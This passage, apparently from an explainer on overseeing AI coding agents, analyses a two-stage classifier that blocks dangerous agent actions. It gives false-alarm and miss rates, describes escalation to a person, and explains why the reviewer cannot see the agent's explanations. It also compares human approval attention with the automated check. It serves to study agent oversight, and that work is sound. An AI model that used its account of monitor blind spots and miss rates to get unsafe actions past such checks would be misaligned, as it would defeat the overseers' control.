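If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the first stage's flags would be correct, compared with about 17% for both stages together. Most blocks would still be false alarms, but each one usually leads to only one retry, because the system tells the agent why it blocked the action and the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

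The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. However, the model is meant to stop dangerous or unauthorized actions, not mistakes such as loading the wrong year's sales. A company can't rely on a list of dangerous commands either, because a text search missed 77% of the unsafe actions in Rahman and colleagues' safety audit.

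Asking a person works only if the person is paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests for approval. 13.6% of the testers stopped it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. When the command came early in a session, about 17% of testers stopped it, but when it came after 50 or more requests, about 5% did. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects.

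If the manager in the worked example were no more attentive than these testers, asking her about a flagged run before the stock order would have an expected cost of about £2,380, and the £2 recheck would be far better. She might do better if the company asked her rarely and about something larger than a single command. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits.
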